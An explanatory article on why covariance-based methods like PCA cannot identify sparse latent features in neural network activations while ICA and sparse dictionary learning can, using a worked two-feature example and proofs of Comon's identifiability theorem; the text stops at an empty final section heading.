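# Why identifying sparse latent features requires higher-order statistics: PCA, ICA and sparse dictionary learning on neural network activations

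## What are latent features, and what does it mean to identify them?

Latent features are hidden variables that combine to produce the quantities an observer can measure. Statisticians have long looked for them with factor analysis, which explains many correlated measurements by a few unseen factors. Signal-processing engineers face the same problem when they try to recover two voices from two microphones that each recorded a different blend of them. Researchers who study the internals of neural networks now look for latent features too, because they suspect that a network's activations are similar blends.

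Each layer of a network turns an input, such as a token of text (a word or part of a word), into a list of d numbers called the activation vector x. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) mainly studies two small language models whose activation vectors have 512 and 1,024 entries. Interpreting such a vector entry by entry rarely works because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, a property known as polysemanticity.

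According to the linear representation hypothesis, the meaningful units are directions in the d-dimensional space, which need not line up with any neuron. In the strong form that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, every activation vector is approximately a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by a strength that changes with the input. They regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, because researchers have also found representations that do not fit it.

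As an equation, the idea is

x = A s = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + sₙaₙ.

Here s₁ to sₙ are the features (or sources), and the columns a₁ to aₙ of the d × n matrix A are their directions. A is called the mixing matrix or dictionary. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) uses the same equation for the voices and the microphones. The observer has many samples of x but knows neither A nor s. Identifying the features means working out A from those samples.

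Most of what follows uses a small example with d = n = 2, a₁ = (2, 0) and a₂ = (1, 1). Each feature is zero on 96% of inputs and equal to +5 or −5, equally often, on the other 4%, independently of the other feature. The activation frequency p is then 0.04, and each feature has mean zero and variance 0.04 × 25 = 1. When only the first feature is active, with value 5, x = (10, 0). When only the second is active, with value 5, x = (5, 5). Over many inputs, 92.16% of the activation vectors are at the origin, 3.84% lie on the line through a₁, another 3.84% lie on the line through a₂, and 0.16% fall elsewhere because both features are active. The two directions would be obvious in a scatter plot, but we can't view a scatter plot in 1,024 dimensions, so we have to find the directions by calculation.

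### Sparsity and superposition

The features in the example are sparse, meaning that they are zero on most inputs. Sparsity produces the telltale lines in the plot, and it also lets a layer hold more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that small trained networks begin to do this as their input features become sparser. Such a representation is called superposition, and a dictionary with n greater than d is called overcomplete. A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so in superposition some columns of A cannot be perpendicular to each other, and a reading along one of them picks up a little of the others.

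Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a case with three nonnegative features in a plane, whose directions have length one and are 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with value t, the dot products of x with the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. Setting the negative numbers to zero recovers all three features exactly. If all three are active with the same value, the directions cancel, x is zero, and no procedure can distinguish this input from one with no active features. But if each feature is active independently with probability p = 0.04, all three are active together on only about 6 inputs in 100,000, so fitting a third feature into two dimensions rarely causes this failure.

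Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because they can also occur without superposition. If two features lie along perpendicular directions rotated 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons, each neuron responds to both features.

Identifying features means finding their directions, the columns of A, and overcompleteness also makes this a separate task from finding the feature values s. If A is square and invertible, anyone who knows A can compute the values as s = A⁻¹x. But when n exceeds d, there are d equations for n unknowns, so we need sparsity to work out the values even if we know A. Shi and colleagues point out that a decoder may also recover feature values accurately while the directions that generated the data remain undetermined.

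### Covariance, whitening and cumulants

Assume from here on that x has mean zero, which subtracting the average vector always achieves. Its covariance matrix is

Σ = E[x xᵀ],

where E stands for the average over inputs. The entry in row j and column k is E[xⱼxₖ]. Intuitively, Σ records how widely the cloud of data spreads in each direction and which coordinates rise and fall together. When the features are uncorrelated and have variance one, Σ = A Aᵀ. In the example its rows are (5, 1) and (1, 1). Means, variances and covariances together make up the second-order statistics of x.

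Whitening is a linear change of coordinates x̃ = V x after which the covariance is the identity matrix:

V Σ Vᵀ = I.

Whitening stretches and squeezes the data cloud until its spread is equal in all directions. A common choice of whitening matrix is V = U Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ, where U and Λ contain the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the covariance matrix Σ, but there are many others. *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis* (2014) shows that a matrix V whitens the data exactly when VᵀV = Σ⁻¹. This condition supplies fewer constraints than V has entries, and any whitening followed by a rotation is also a whitening.

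Whitening narrows the search for A. The new mixing matrix VA satisfies (VA)(VA)ᵀ = V Σ Vᵀ = I, so when A is square, the columns of VA are perpendicular and have length one. In the example, a₁ and a₂ are 45 degrees apart, and the recipe above maps them to (3, −1)/√10 and (1, 3)/√10, which are perpendicular and rotated about 18 degrees from the axes, so only that angle remains to be found. In d dimensions, an orthogonal matrix has d(d − 1)/2 free parameters and a general matrix has d², which is why Hyvärinen and Oja write that whitening solves half of the problem.

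The other half needs information that covariances lack. Two variables are uncorrelated if their covariance is zero. They are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other, which is a much stronger condition. Hyvärinen and Oja give the example of a pair (y₁, y₂) that takes the values (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) with equal probability. The covariance is zero, but the variables are dependent, since y₂ must be zero whenever y₁ is non-zero. Squaring the variables reveals the dependence, because E[y₁²y₂²] is 0, whereas independence would make it 1/4.

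Averages of third and fourth powers belong to the higher-order statistics, a label for everything about a distribution that its mean and covariance leave open. The tidiest way to package them is as cumulants. The cumulants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on of a variable y are the Taylor coefficients of log E[exp(iωy)] in powers of iω, each multiplied by the matching factorial. For a variable with mean zero the ones that matter here are

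κ₂ = E[y²], κ₃ = E[y³], κ₄ = E[y⁴] − 3(E[y²])².

The subtracted term in κ₄ is the fourth moment of a Gaussian with the same variance, so κ₄ measures how much heavier the tails are than a Gaussian's. The textbook *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja, 2001) lists two properties of cumulants that ordinary moments lack. When independent variables are summed, their cumulants add, and all cumulants above order two are zero for a Gaussian.

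Dividing the fourth cumulant by the squared variance removes the effect of scale and gives the excess kurtosis, κ₄/κ₂². It is zero for a Gaussian, negative for a flat distribution such as the uniform one, and large for a variable that is usually near zero and occasionally far from it. For a feature like those in the example, with values 0 and ±1/√p, it equals 1/p − 3, which is 22 at p = 0.04 and 97 at p = 0.01. It is also zero at p = 1/3, although the feature is not Gaussian, so zero excess kurtosis does not prove that a variable is Gaussian. Mixing the features lowers the excess kurtosis. The first coordinate of x in the example is 2s₁ + s₂. Its fourth cumulant is 2⁴ × 22 + 22 = 374 and its variance is 5, so its excess kurtosis is 374/25, or about 15, compared with 22 for either feature alone.

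### Four methods and what they optimise

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the unit vector w that maximizes wᵀΣw, the variance of the data along w. It then repeats the search among vectors perpendicular to those already found. It uses only the covariance matrix Σ of the data. PCA gives the best reconstruction of x from a limited number of directions, but using it to find features means assuming that they lie along perpendicular directions of high variance. In the example, the feature directions are at 0 and 45 degrees, but PCA returns directions at 13 and 103 degrees.

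Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for a matrix W that makes the coordinates of y = Wx as independent as possible. One standard objective is to minimise their mutual information, Σᵢ H(yᵢ) − H(y), where H is entropy. It is zero exactly when the coordinates are independent. On whitened data, minimising it amounts to maximising the coordinates' total non-Gaussianity. Basic ICA assumes independent sources, at most one of them Gaussian, and as many sources as dimensions. Comon (1994) proved that the mixing matrix A is identifiable under these assumptions.

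Sparse dictionary learning drops the limit on the number of sources. Given samples x₁ to x_N, it seeks a dictionary D and a code zᵢ for each sample that minimise the total squared error

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − D zᵢ‖²

while each code has only a few non-zero entries. It assumes that a few features suffice for any one input, and its objective makes no explicit demand for independence. The kinship with ICA is nonetheless close. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, find only two real differences between ICA and a probabilistic version of dictionary learning, namely the larger number of components and the presence of noise.

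Classical dictionary learning solves a separate optimisation problem for every sample, which becomes too slow for the volume of activations from a language model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces that search with a small neural network. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues trained, the network computes c = ReLU(Mx + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and reconstructs the activation vector as x̂ = Mᵀc. Training minimises

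‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖c‖₁.

The second term is the sum of the entries of c, which are all non-negative, multiplied by a constant λ that sets the strength of the penalty. Counting the non-zero entries would measure sparsity more directly, but the derivative of that count is zero almost everywhere, so it provides no useful gradient for training. The rows of M are the dictionary, and the training procedure keeps each row at length one. Otherwise the network could lower the penalty without making c any sparser, by shrinking c and lengthening the rows to compensate.

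Using an SAE assumes that features are sparse and non-negative, and that a single linear reading and a threshold can detect each one. A feature that takes both signs, like those in the example, needs two hidden units. The penalty and the ReLU also make an SAE depend on more than second-order statistics. Without them, the expected squared error would depend on the data only through Σ, as in PCA. A variable's variance does not determine its average absolute value, which is 0.2 for a feature of the example and about 0.8 for a Gaussian, though both have variance one.

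### What "identifiable" means

All four methods return an answer on any data whatever. Whether the answer is the only one that fits is a matter of identifiability. A statistical model with parameter θ is identifiable if different parameters always give different distributions of the data:

P(x; θ₁) = P(x; θ₂) for all x implies θ₁ = θ₂.

In their 2023 paper, Hyvärinen and colleagues stress that identifiability is a property of the model, not of the estimation method. They illustrate this with a coin. If the only parameter is the probability of heads, we can estimate it from enough tosses. But suppose a computer simulates the coin by drawing a number from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ and reporting heads whenever the number is at least zero. The probability of heads then depends only on μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives 69% heads, and so does a mean of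 2 with a standard deviation of 4, so we cannot tell the two apart however many tosses we observe.

Strictly speaking, x = A s is never identifiable. We can swap two features along with their columns, reverse the sign of a feature and its column, or double a feature and halve its column, all without changing x. Because the scale is arbitrary, we can set every feature's variance to one by convention. The example then still has eight equivalent mixing matrices, from two orders and four choices of sign. These ambiguities are harmless because all eight matrices describe the same two lines in the plane, and someone interpreting the network wants to find these lines. In this field, "identifiable" therefore means unique apart from order, sign and scale.

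A method may return the wrong lines because it has too little data, in which case more data helps. A feature that is active on one token in a million appears only about ten times in ten million tokens, which is too few to estimate its direction well from noisy activations. Hyvärinen and colleagues warn in their textbook that estimating higher-order statistics takes many more samples than estimating covariances, and that a few extreme values may largely determine the estimated kurtosis.

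More data does not help if a method relies on statistics that are the same for the right answer and for wrong ones. A method that uses only the covariance Σ cannot distinguish two different matrices A and B when AAᵀ = BBᵀ, even if an infinite sample gives it Σ exactly. The full distribution of x may well distinguish them, but only a method that uses more than Σ can take advantage of this. Covariance is still the natural place to start, because it takes little compute, is comparatively easy to estimate, and determines A up to a rotation of the features. The remaining problem is to find which statistics of x determine the rotation, and therefore A.

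## Why can covariance not single out the features?

Covariance cannot single out the features because every rotation of them gives the same matrix. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and have variance one, so that Σ = A Aᵀ. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, meaning that Q Qᵀ = I (a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection). Then AQ is another dictionary, and

(AQ)(AQ)ᵀ = A Q Qᵀ Aᵀ = A Aᵀ = Σ.

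The features for the dictionary AQ are s′ = Qᵀs. They are also uncorrelated with variance one, and they reproduce every activation vector exactly, since (AQ)(Qᵀs) = As = x. If A is square and invertible, every square dictionary with this covariance has the form AQ for some orthogonal Q, because B Bᵀ = A Aᵀ implies that A⁻¹B is orthogonal.

In the running example, with a₁ = (2, 0) and a₂ = (1, 1), a rotation by 45 degrees gives a dictionary with columns (3, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2. These point at 18 and 135 degrees, and neither lies along a feature, yet the covariance matrix still has rows (5, 1) and (1, 1). To make the first column of AQ point along any nonzero vector v, we can scale A⁻¹v to length one and use it as the first column of Q. The covariance matrix therefore doesn't rule out any direction for a column. It only fixes how long a column in that direction must be and which other columns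 can accompany it.

When the features are sparse, statistics other than covariance easily distinguish the two dictionaries. The rotated features, (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₂ − s₁)/√2, are each non-zero on 7.76% of inputs, compared with 4% for each original feature, and both are non-zero whenever exactly one of the original features is active.

With Gaussian features there is no such difference to find. The density of x is then

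p(x) = (2π)^(−d/2) |Σ|^(−1/2) exp(−½ xᵀΣ⁻¹x),

and A enters it only through Σ. The dictionaries A and AQ give the same distribution, so no method can choose between them with any amount of data. Insisting on independence does not help either, because jointly Gaussian variables that are uncorrelated are also independent, which makes the rotated features just as independent as the originals. Hyvärinen and colleagues call this the factor rotation indeterminacy, after the field that first struggled with it.

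### The rotation problem in factor analysis

In the 1930s the psychologist Louis Thurstone developed multiple factor analysis, hoping that each factor would be a "scientifically meaningful category". *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) illustrates the method with an exam. An analyst summarises the students' answers in two dimensions, rotates the axes, and may find that one axis looks like linguistic intelligence and the other like logical-mathematical intelligence. The rotated axes summarise the answers exactly as well as the original ones. Charles Spearman and others therefore objected that the data gave no reason to prefer one set of axes to another, and in 1956 Anderson and Rubin proved them right for Gaussian factors.

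Practitioners kept rotating the factors because the results were often easier to interpret. Their most popular method is varimax, which Henry Kaiser published in 1958. It picks the rotation that maximizes the variance of the squared coordinates within each column. Rohe and Zeng argue that varimax worked because real factors are often not Gaussian, and because Kaiser's criterion contains fourth powers and so uses more than covariances. When they plotted pairs of principal components for the words in 300,000 *New York Times* articles, they saw streaks radiating from the origin, like the two lines in the running example. Varimax rotated the streaks onto the axes.

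The same limit applies to the colours of natural scenes. *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes* (2026) uses sparse coding because plots of the principal components show heavy-tailed structure that PCA cannot model.

### What PCA returns

PCA does return a definite set of axes, so it must settle the rotation somehow. The singular value decomposition shows how. It writes any square matrix as a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation:

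A = U Λ^(1/2) Rᵀ,

where U and R are orthogonal and Λ is diagonal. Substituting this into Σ = A Aᵀ gives Σ = U Λ Uᵀ, because RᵀR = I. The matrix R has dropped out. *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis* uses this to divide the work of ICA into two stages, with U and Λ coming from the covariance and R from the assumption that the sources are independent. PCA stops after the first stage. The principal components are the columns of U, also known as the left singular vectors of A.

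PCA returns the feature directions if the columns of A are perpendicular and have different lengths, so that the features contribute different variances. For instance, if the columns are (2, 0) and (0, 1), Σ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and PCA returns both directions. If we shorten the first column to (1, 0), Σ becomes the identity matrix. Every direction then has the same variance, so PCA cannot single out the feature directions.

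Nearly equal variances also cause problems. With 10,000 samples, the estimated covariance of two independent features with variance one is typically off by about 0.01. If the true variances are 1.01 and 1.00, an error of that size rotates the principal components by about 32 degrees, even if both variance estimates are exact.

Ridgeway (2016), in *A Survey of Inductive Biases for Factorial Representation-Learning*, compares PCA and ICA on nine images of 11 × 11 pixels. The images show every combination of positions for two rectangles, one on the left and one on the right, which move independently. With either method, four components plus the average image reproduce all nine images. Each ICA component describes one side of the image, but the PCA components do not reveal the two separate causes. This is probably because the two sides have matching variances, so the covariance matrix provides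 no basis for separating them.

Ridgeway also writes that PCA representations are unique only up to rotation. This is true if we judge them only by reconstruction error, which stays the same when we rotate the retained components among themselves. Ranking directions by variance does select one set of axes when the variances differ, but using that ranking is a convention.

When the columns of A are oblique, PCA gives the wrong directions even with unlimited data. In the running example the eigenvalues of Σ are 3 + √5 and 3 − √5, or about 5.24 and 0.76. The first principal component, which lies between the two features at 13 degrees, accounts for 87% of the variance. After rescaling to variance one, the coordinates along the two components are

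0.85 s₁ + 0.53 s₂ and −0.53 s₁ + 0.85 s₂.

An input with only the first feature active, x = (10, 0), has coordinates 9.7 and −2.3 along the two components before rescaling. An input with only the second feature active, x = (5, 5), has coordinates 6.0 and 3.7. The first component responds to both features, so it is polysemantic, like many single neurons.

The principal components also depend on how often each feature is active. If the second feature becomes active four times as often, on 16% of inputs, its variance rises to 4 and the first principal component rotates from 13 to 32 degrees, even though neither feature's direction has changed. A researcher who ran PCA on activations from two collections of text could therefore get different directions from the same dictionary.

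PCA can also miss a hidden direction entirely. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) analyses data with two hidden directions whose strengths depend on each other but are uncorrelated. The covariance matrix contains no information about one of the directions, so neither PCA nor a linear autoencoder can find it. A nonlinear autoencoder can find it by using the higher-order dependence between the two strengths.

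### Why PCA ranks rare features low

Sparse features pose a further difficulty, because PCA ranks directions by variance and a rare feature has little of it. Suppose a feature contributes a vector of length m when it is active and is active on a share p of inputs. It then adds about pm² to the variance along its direction. For m = 5 this gives the following contributions:

| Activation frequency p | Variance added | Size m needed to add a variance of 1 |
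|---|---|---|
| 4 in 100 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.25 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0025 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000025 | 1,000 |

A fluctuation of ±0.05 on every input also has a variance of 0.0025. PCA therefore gives it the same rank as the feature that occurs once in 10,000 inputs, even though that feature is a hundred times larger when it appears. An analyst who keeps only the leading components may discard such rare features. In a layer with 768 dimensions and an average variance of one per dimension, components that hold 99% of the variance leave out 7.68 units, which is as much as 3,072 of these features contribute together.

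A feature can be rarely active and still important to the network. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy model from earlier work in which each feature has a probability of being zero and an importance weight that multiplies its error in the training objective. The experimenter can set these two values independently.

Measurements on language models also show that a high-variance direction can carry little information about a given property. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the first principal component, which is the direction with the most variance, explains at most 1.4% of the variation in token frequency (how common a token is) in each of eight models. With that component removed, the activations still explain between 91.5% and 94.0% of it. The first component may be informative about other properties.

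### More unknowns than equations

Counting parameters also shows the ambiguity. A covariance matrix is symmetric, so it has d(d + 1)/2 free entries. For d = 768, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model, that is 295,296. A square dictionary has 768² = 589,824 unknown entries, so the covariance leaves 294,528 degrees of freedom undetermined. This is the number of free parameters in a rotation of 768-dimensional space.

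The covariance matrix constrains an overcomplete dictionary much less. A dictionary with 4,096 directions has 3,145,728 entries, more than ten for every distinct entry in the covariance matrix. The covariance does not even determine the number of features, since three equally long directions spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane can produce the same covariance as two perpendicular ones.

### When several covariance matrices are enough

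The argument so far assumes a single covariance matrix. Adding a second can be enough to identify A, even if all the features are Gaussian, provided it weights the features differently. One such approach uses the order of the data in time, and another uses variances that change. According to Hyvärinen and colleagues, Cardoso listed these two approaches and non-Gaussianity as the "three easy routes" to ICA.

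Activation vectors from a text come in a sequence, so we can also compute a covariance between each vector and the one τ tokens later. If the features are uncorrelated with each other at every lag, this lagged covariance is

Σ_τ = E[x_t x_{t+τ}ᵀ] = A L Aᵀ,

where L is a diagonal matrix containing each feature's covariance with its own later value. For a square, invertible A, combining the two matrices gives

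Σ_τ Σ⁻¹ = A L A⁻¹.

The eigenvectors of this product are the columns of A, and they are unique up to scale if the entries of L are all different. Suppose that in the running example the first feature has a correlation of 0.9 from one token to the next and the second a correlation of 0.1. Then Σ₁Σ⁻¹ has rows (0.9, −0.8) and (0, 0.1), and its eigenvectors point along (1, 0) and (1, 1), the directions of the two features. Σ₁ can distinguish rotated features from the original ones because rotated features are correlated with each other across tokens, even though they are uncorrelated at any single token.

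*Separation of uncorrelated stationary time series using autocovariance matrices* (Miettinen, Illner and colleagues, 2014) describes two algorithms built on this idea. AMUSE, from 1990, uses a single lag, which is a weakness because nobody knows in advance whether the features' autocorrelations differ at that lag. SOBI, from 1997, uses several lags and looks for the rotation that brings all the lagged covariance matrices as close to diagonal as possible. *Generic uniqueness of a structured matrix factorization* (2016) proves that, under further conditions, A is still unique for almost all choices of the matrices involved when there are more sources than dimensions.

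Changing variances work in much the same way. Suppose the features have variances 1.5 and 0.5 in one segment of the data, and 0.5 and 1.5 in another. If Σ_a and Σ_b are the covariance matrices of the two segments, then Σ_a Σ_b⁻¹ = A L A⁻¹, where L now contains the variance ratios 3 and 1/3, and the eigenvectors again give the columns of A. If both variances had doubled between segments, the two ratios would be equal and the eigenvectors would not identify the columns of A.

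*Large-Sample Properties of Non-Stationary Source Separation for Gaussian Signals* (Bachoc, Muehlmann and colleagues, 2022) studies a version with many short blocks. The method whitens the data with the average block covariance, then finds the rotation that best diagonalises all the block covariances together. For independent Gaussian sources, Bachoc and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the correct answer, apart from order and sign, as the number of blocks grows. The main condition is that the sources' variances differ by at least a fixed amount in a share of the blocks that does not shrink to zero.

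This exception is closely related to the general rule, because changing variance appears as non-Gaussianity once the data are pooled. If we pool the two segments above and ignore which segment each sample came from, the distribution of each Gaussian feature becomes a mixture of a wide and a narrow Gaussian, with an excess kurtosis of 0.75.

Researchers could try the time-based approach on language models, whose features seem to have a suitable structure. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the features found by standard SAEs show patterns across tokens, even though these SAEs process each token separately, and examines whether features differ in how long they persist. However, the approach would be difficult to apply. With a single lag, 768 features would need 768 different autocorrelations between −1 and 1, so neighbouring values would be at most 0.0026 apart on average,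 and small estimation errors would mix the features' directions. Features that tend to follow one another in text would also violate the assumption that different features are uncorrelated across time. Ordinary PCA does not use token order, because it pools all tokens into one covariance matrix.

### Weighting parameters by covariance

The ambiguity carries over to methods that use activation covariance to judge a network's parameters. Consider a layer that multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. If we change W by ΔW, the mean squared change in the layer's output is

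E‖ΔW x‖² = trace(ΔW Σ ΔWᵀ).

This score depends on the features only through Σ, so every change to the weights gets the same score whether the true dictionary is A or AQ. We therefore cannot use the scores to tell which dictionary is right.

A fuller measure also takes account of how the output affects the loss. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, so that the gradient with respect to the weights is g xᵀ. The Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the network's predictions are to each pair of weights, is

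F = E[(x xᵀ) ⊗ (g gᵀ)].

The Kronecker product ⊗ contains every product of an entry of one matrix with an entry of the other, so the entries of F are fourth-order moments of the form E[xᵢxⱼgₖgₗ]. They can capture that certain activations occur with large gradients, which neither covariance matrix can do alone.

For a 768 × 768 weight matrix, F has about 348 billion entries. Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, made it manageable with an approximation known as K-FAC:

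F ≈ E[x xᵀ] ⊗ E[g gᵀ].

Only two 768 × 768 matrices remain. Martens and Grosse show that the error in each entry is

κ(xᵢ, xⱼ, gₖ, gₗ) + E[xᵢ] κ(xⱼ, gₖ, gₗ) + E[xⱼ] κ(xᵢ, gₖ, gₗ),

where κ with several arguments is a joint cumulant, the counterpart for several variables of the cumulants introduced earlier. All three terms are zero if the activations and gradients are jointly Gaussian. The approximation thus removes precisely the higher-order part. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the errors added up to 2,894, against an upper bound of 4,135 calculated from the sizes of the cumulants.

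In the running example, suppose the layer has one output, and g is +1 or −1, equally often, when the first feature is active and 0 otherwise. The full Fisher matrix is then a₁a₁ᵀ + 0.04 a₂a₂ᵀ, and its leading eigenvector is within 0.6 degrees of the first feature. K-FAC loses this alignment because it gives 0.04 Σ, whose leading eigenvector is at 13 degrees, just as in PCA. The full matrix does well here because g is nonzero only when the first feature is active, but it is not a general solution. Martens and Grosse point out that F is the covariance matrix of the gradients. Its eigenvectors are therefore the gradients' principal components, and the rotation argument applies to them too.

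K-FAC also shares PCA's difficulty with rare features. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) split weight matrices of a 7-billion-parameter language model into components built from the eigenvectors of the two K-FAC matrices. In three layers, they kept only the highest-ranked components, which together held 60% of the total curvature. The model's exact recitation of memorised training passages fell from 99.9% to 3.4%, while its logical reasoning scores stayed between 95% and 106% of their original level.

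The edit also damaged factual recall unevenly. Accuracy changed by a few percentage points on common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% on the rarest, which pairs companies with their chief executives. (The ordering by frequency is approximate and comes from a related model.) Merullo and colleagues explain that weight directions used by only a few examples average out to low curvature over a whole dataset. The covariances therefore helped separate widely shared directions from rarely used ones, but the model still needed some of the directions they ranked low.

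Researchers still use K-FAC on language models, and some correct for its assumption that activations and gradients are independent. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that this assumption fails in practice and points to a refinement called EK-FAC, which remeasures how much the gradients vary along each K-FAC direction. This restores some of the missing fourth-order information, but EK-FAC keeps the same directions, which on the activation side are still the eigenvectors of E[x xᵀ].

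## Why does non-Gaussianity make the features identifiable?

Non-Gaussianity makes the features identifiable because rotating independent features so that they mix makes them dependent unless they are Gaussian. Covariance determines A only up to a rotation. If we know the true features are independent, we can reject every rotation that produces dependent ones. This leaves only the correct dictionary when at most one feature is Gaussian.

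Engineers used non-Gaussianity to separate mixed signals before they could explain why it worked. In 1985 Ans, Hérault and Jutten showed that nonlinear functions of the mixed signals can be used to separate them. According to *On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation* (Pavan and Miranda, 2018), little was known at the time about why such methods worked or what their limits were. Pierre Comon answered both questions in the early 1990s, most fully in *Independent component analysis, A new concept?* (1994).

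### Comon's theorem

Let x = A s, where the features s₁ to sₙ are mutually independent and none is constant. Suppose there are at most as many features as dimensions (n ≤ d), and A has full column rank, meaning that no column is a linear combination of the others. Then A is identifiable if and only if at most one feature is Gaussian.

The theorem doesn't require the features to be sparse or to share a distribution, and we don't need to know their distributions in advance. It assumes that we know the distribution of x exactly, so it doesn't address sample size. Wang and Seigal (2026), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, state it for a square A and add that it extends to fewer features than dimensions (n < d). In that case, the activation vectors all lie in an n-dimensional subspace, which PCA finds exactly because the variance is zero in every direction perpendicular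 to it. Within that subspace A is square and invertible, so it is enough to prove the theorem for n = d.

### The proof

Suppose two dictionaries A and B explain the same data, meaning that As and Br have the same distribution, where s and r each have independent features with variance one. Both dictionaries then give the same covariance, AAᵀ = BBᵀ, so the matrix Q = B⁻¹A is orthogonal. Qs has the same distribution as r, so its coordinates are independent. This step is equivalent to whitening the data, and it reduces the theorem to the question of which orthogonal matrices Q make the coordinates of Qs independent.

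Signed permutation matrices qualify. Each has a single non-zero entry, +1 or −1, in every row and column, so it only reorders the features and flips some of their signs. We have to show that no other matrix qualifies.

The tool for this is a theorem that Darmois and Skitovich published independently in 1953. Take independent variables s₁ to sₙ and form two weighted sums,

v₁ = a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ and v₂ = b₁s₁ + … + bₙsₙ.

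If v₁ and v₂ are independent, then every sᵢ that appears in both sums (aᵢbᵢ ≠ 0) is Gaussian or constant.

Suppose that column i of Q has non-zero entries in two rows, j and k. Then sᵢ contributes to both yⱼ and yₖ, which are independent, so sᵢ must be Gaussian. Since at most one feature is Gaussian, at most one column of Q can have more than one non-zero entry.

No column can have more than one non-zero entry. If n − 1 columns have a single non-zero entry each, those entries are in different rows, because the columns are perpendicular. The last column is perpendicular to all of them, so it must be zero in those n − 1 rows and can have only one non-zero entry. Q is therefore a signed permutation. Since A = BQ, the two dictionaries have the same columns apart from order and sign.

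The argument uses only two coordinates of y at a time, so a method that makes every pair of its outputs independent has found the features. The theorem still assumes that the features themselves are mutually independent.

The "only if" half of the theorem is the factor rotation indeterminacy again, since two Gaussian features are enough to produce it.

### Why a rotation spoils independence

The proof of the Darmois-Skitovich theorem is short for two features with finite variance. Let ψ(ω) = log E[exp(iωs)], the function whose Taylor coefficients give the cumulants. Rotate two features by an angle θ:

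y₁ = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ and y₂ = −s₁ sin θ + s₂ cos θ.

Because s₁ and s₂ are independent, the corresponding function of the pair (y₁, y₂) is a sum,

log E[exp(iω₁y₁ + iω₂y₂)] = ψ₁(u) + ψ₂(v),

with u = ω₁ cos θ − ω₂ sin θ and v = ω₁ sin θ + ω₂ cos θ. If y₁ and y₂ are also independent, the left side is a function of ω₁ plus a function of ω₂. Differentiating it with respect to ω₁ and then ω₂ must give zero, so

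sin θ cos θ [ψ₂″(v) − ψ₁″(u)] = 0.

Unless θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, ψ₁″(u) = ψ₂″(v). But u and v can vary separately, so both second derivatives must be constant. Then ψ₁ and ψ₂ are quadratic, and only a Gaussian has a quadratic ψ.

The features of the running example, which equal ±5 on 4% of inputs and zero otherwise, fail this condition. For them ψ(ω) = log(0.96 + 0.04 cos 5ω), whose second derivative is −1 at ω = 0 and about +1.09 at ω = π/5. For a Gaussian with variance one, the second derivative is −1 everywhere. We can also detect the dependence with an ordinary average. After a rotation by 45 degrees, y₁ and y₂ are uncorrelated, but E[y₁²y₂²] is 12, when it would be 1 if they were independent.

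The algebra is harder with more than two variables. Pavan and Miranda outline the general proof, in which independence forces each ψ to be a polynomial and a theorem by Marcinkiewicz then rules out every degree above two. Pavan and Miranda trace the idea to James Clerk Maxwell's work on the velocities of gas molecules. If the velocity components are independent along one set of axes and no direction is special, they are independent along every set of axes, and the distribution must be Gaussian.

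### A proof through second derivatives

Theis (2004) gave a more direct proof of Comon's result in *A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation*. The proof uses the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the log density. The coordinates of a random vector are independent if and only if this matrix is diagonal everywhere, because independence means that the log density is a sum of functions that each depend on one coordinate.

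Hyvärinen and colleagues develop the same idea into a proof of about a page, for features with smooth densities. If y = Qs, the Hessian of the log density of y is

H = Q D Qᵀ,

where D is diagonal and contains the second derivative of each feature's log density at its current value. This is an eigendecomposition, with the columns of Q as eigenvectors and the entries of D as eigenvalues. If the coordinates of y are independent, H is itself diagonal. When the eigenvalues all differ, the eigenvectors of a diagonal matrix are the coordinate axes, which makes Q a signed permutation.

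We still need a point where the eigenvalues differ. The second derivative of a non-Gaussian feature's log-density varies with the feature's value, so we can choose values that make all the entries of D distinct. This still works if one feature is Gaussian, because we can choose the other features' values so that their entries differ from its constant entry. But if all the features are Gaussian with variance one, D is −I at every point, so H is −I for every Q.

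Distinct eigenvalues identify the features, as in the earlier method that compares two covariance matrices. Here the eigenvalues come from a single distribution, because the curvature of its log density varies from point to point. Features that take only a few values, like those in the running example, have no density to differentiate, but Hyvärinen and colleagues note that the proof also works with characteristic functions, as in the calculation with ψ above.

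### When several features are Gaussian

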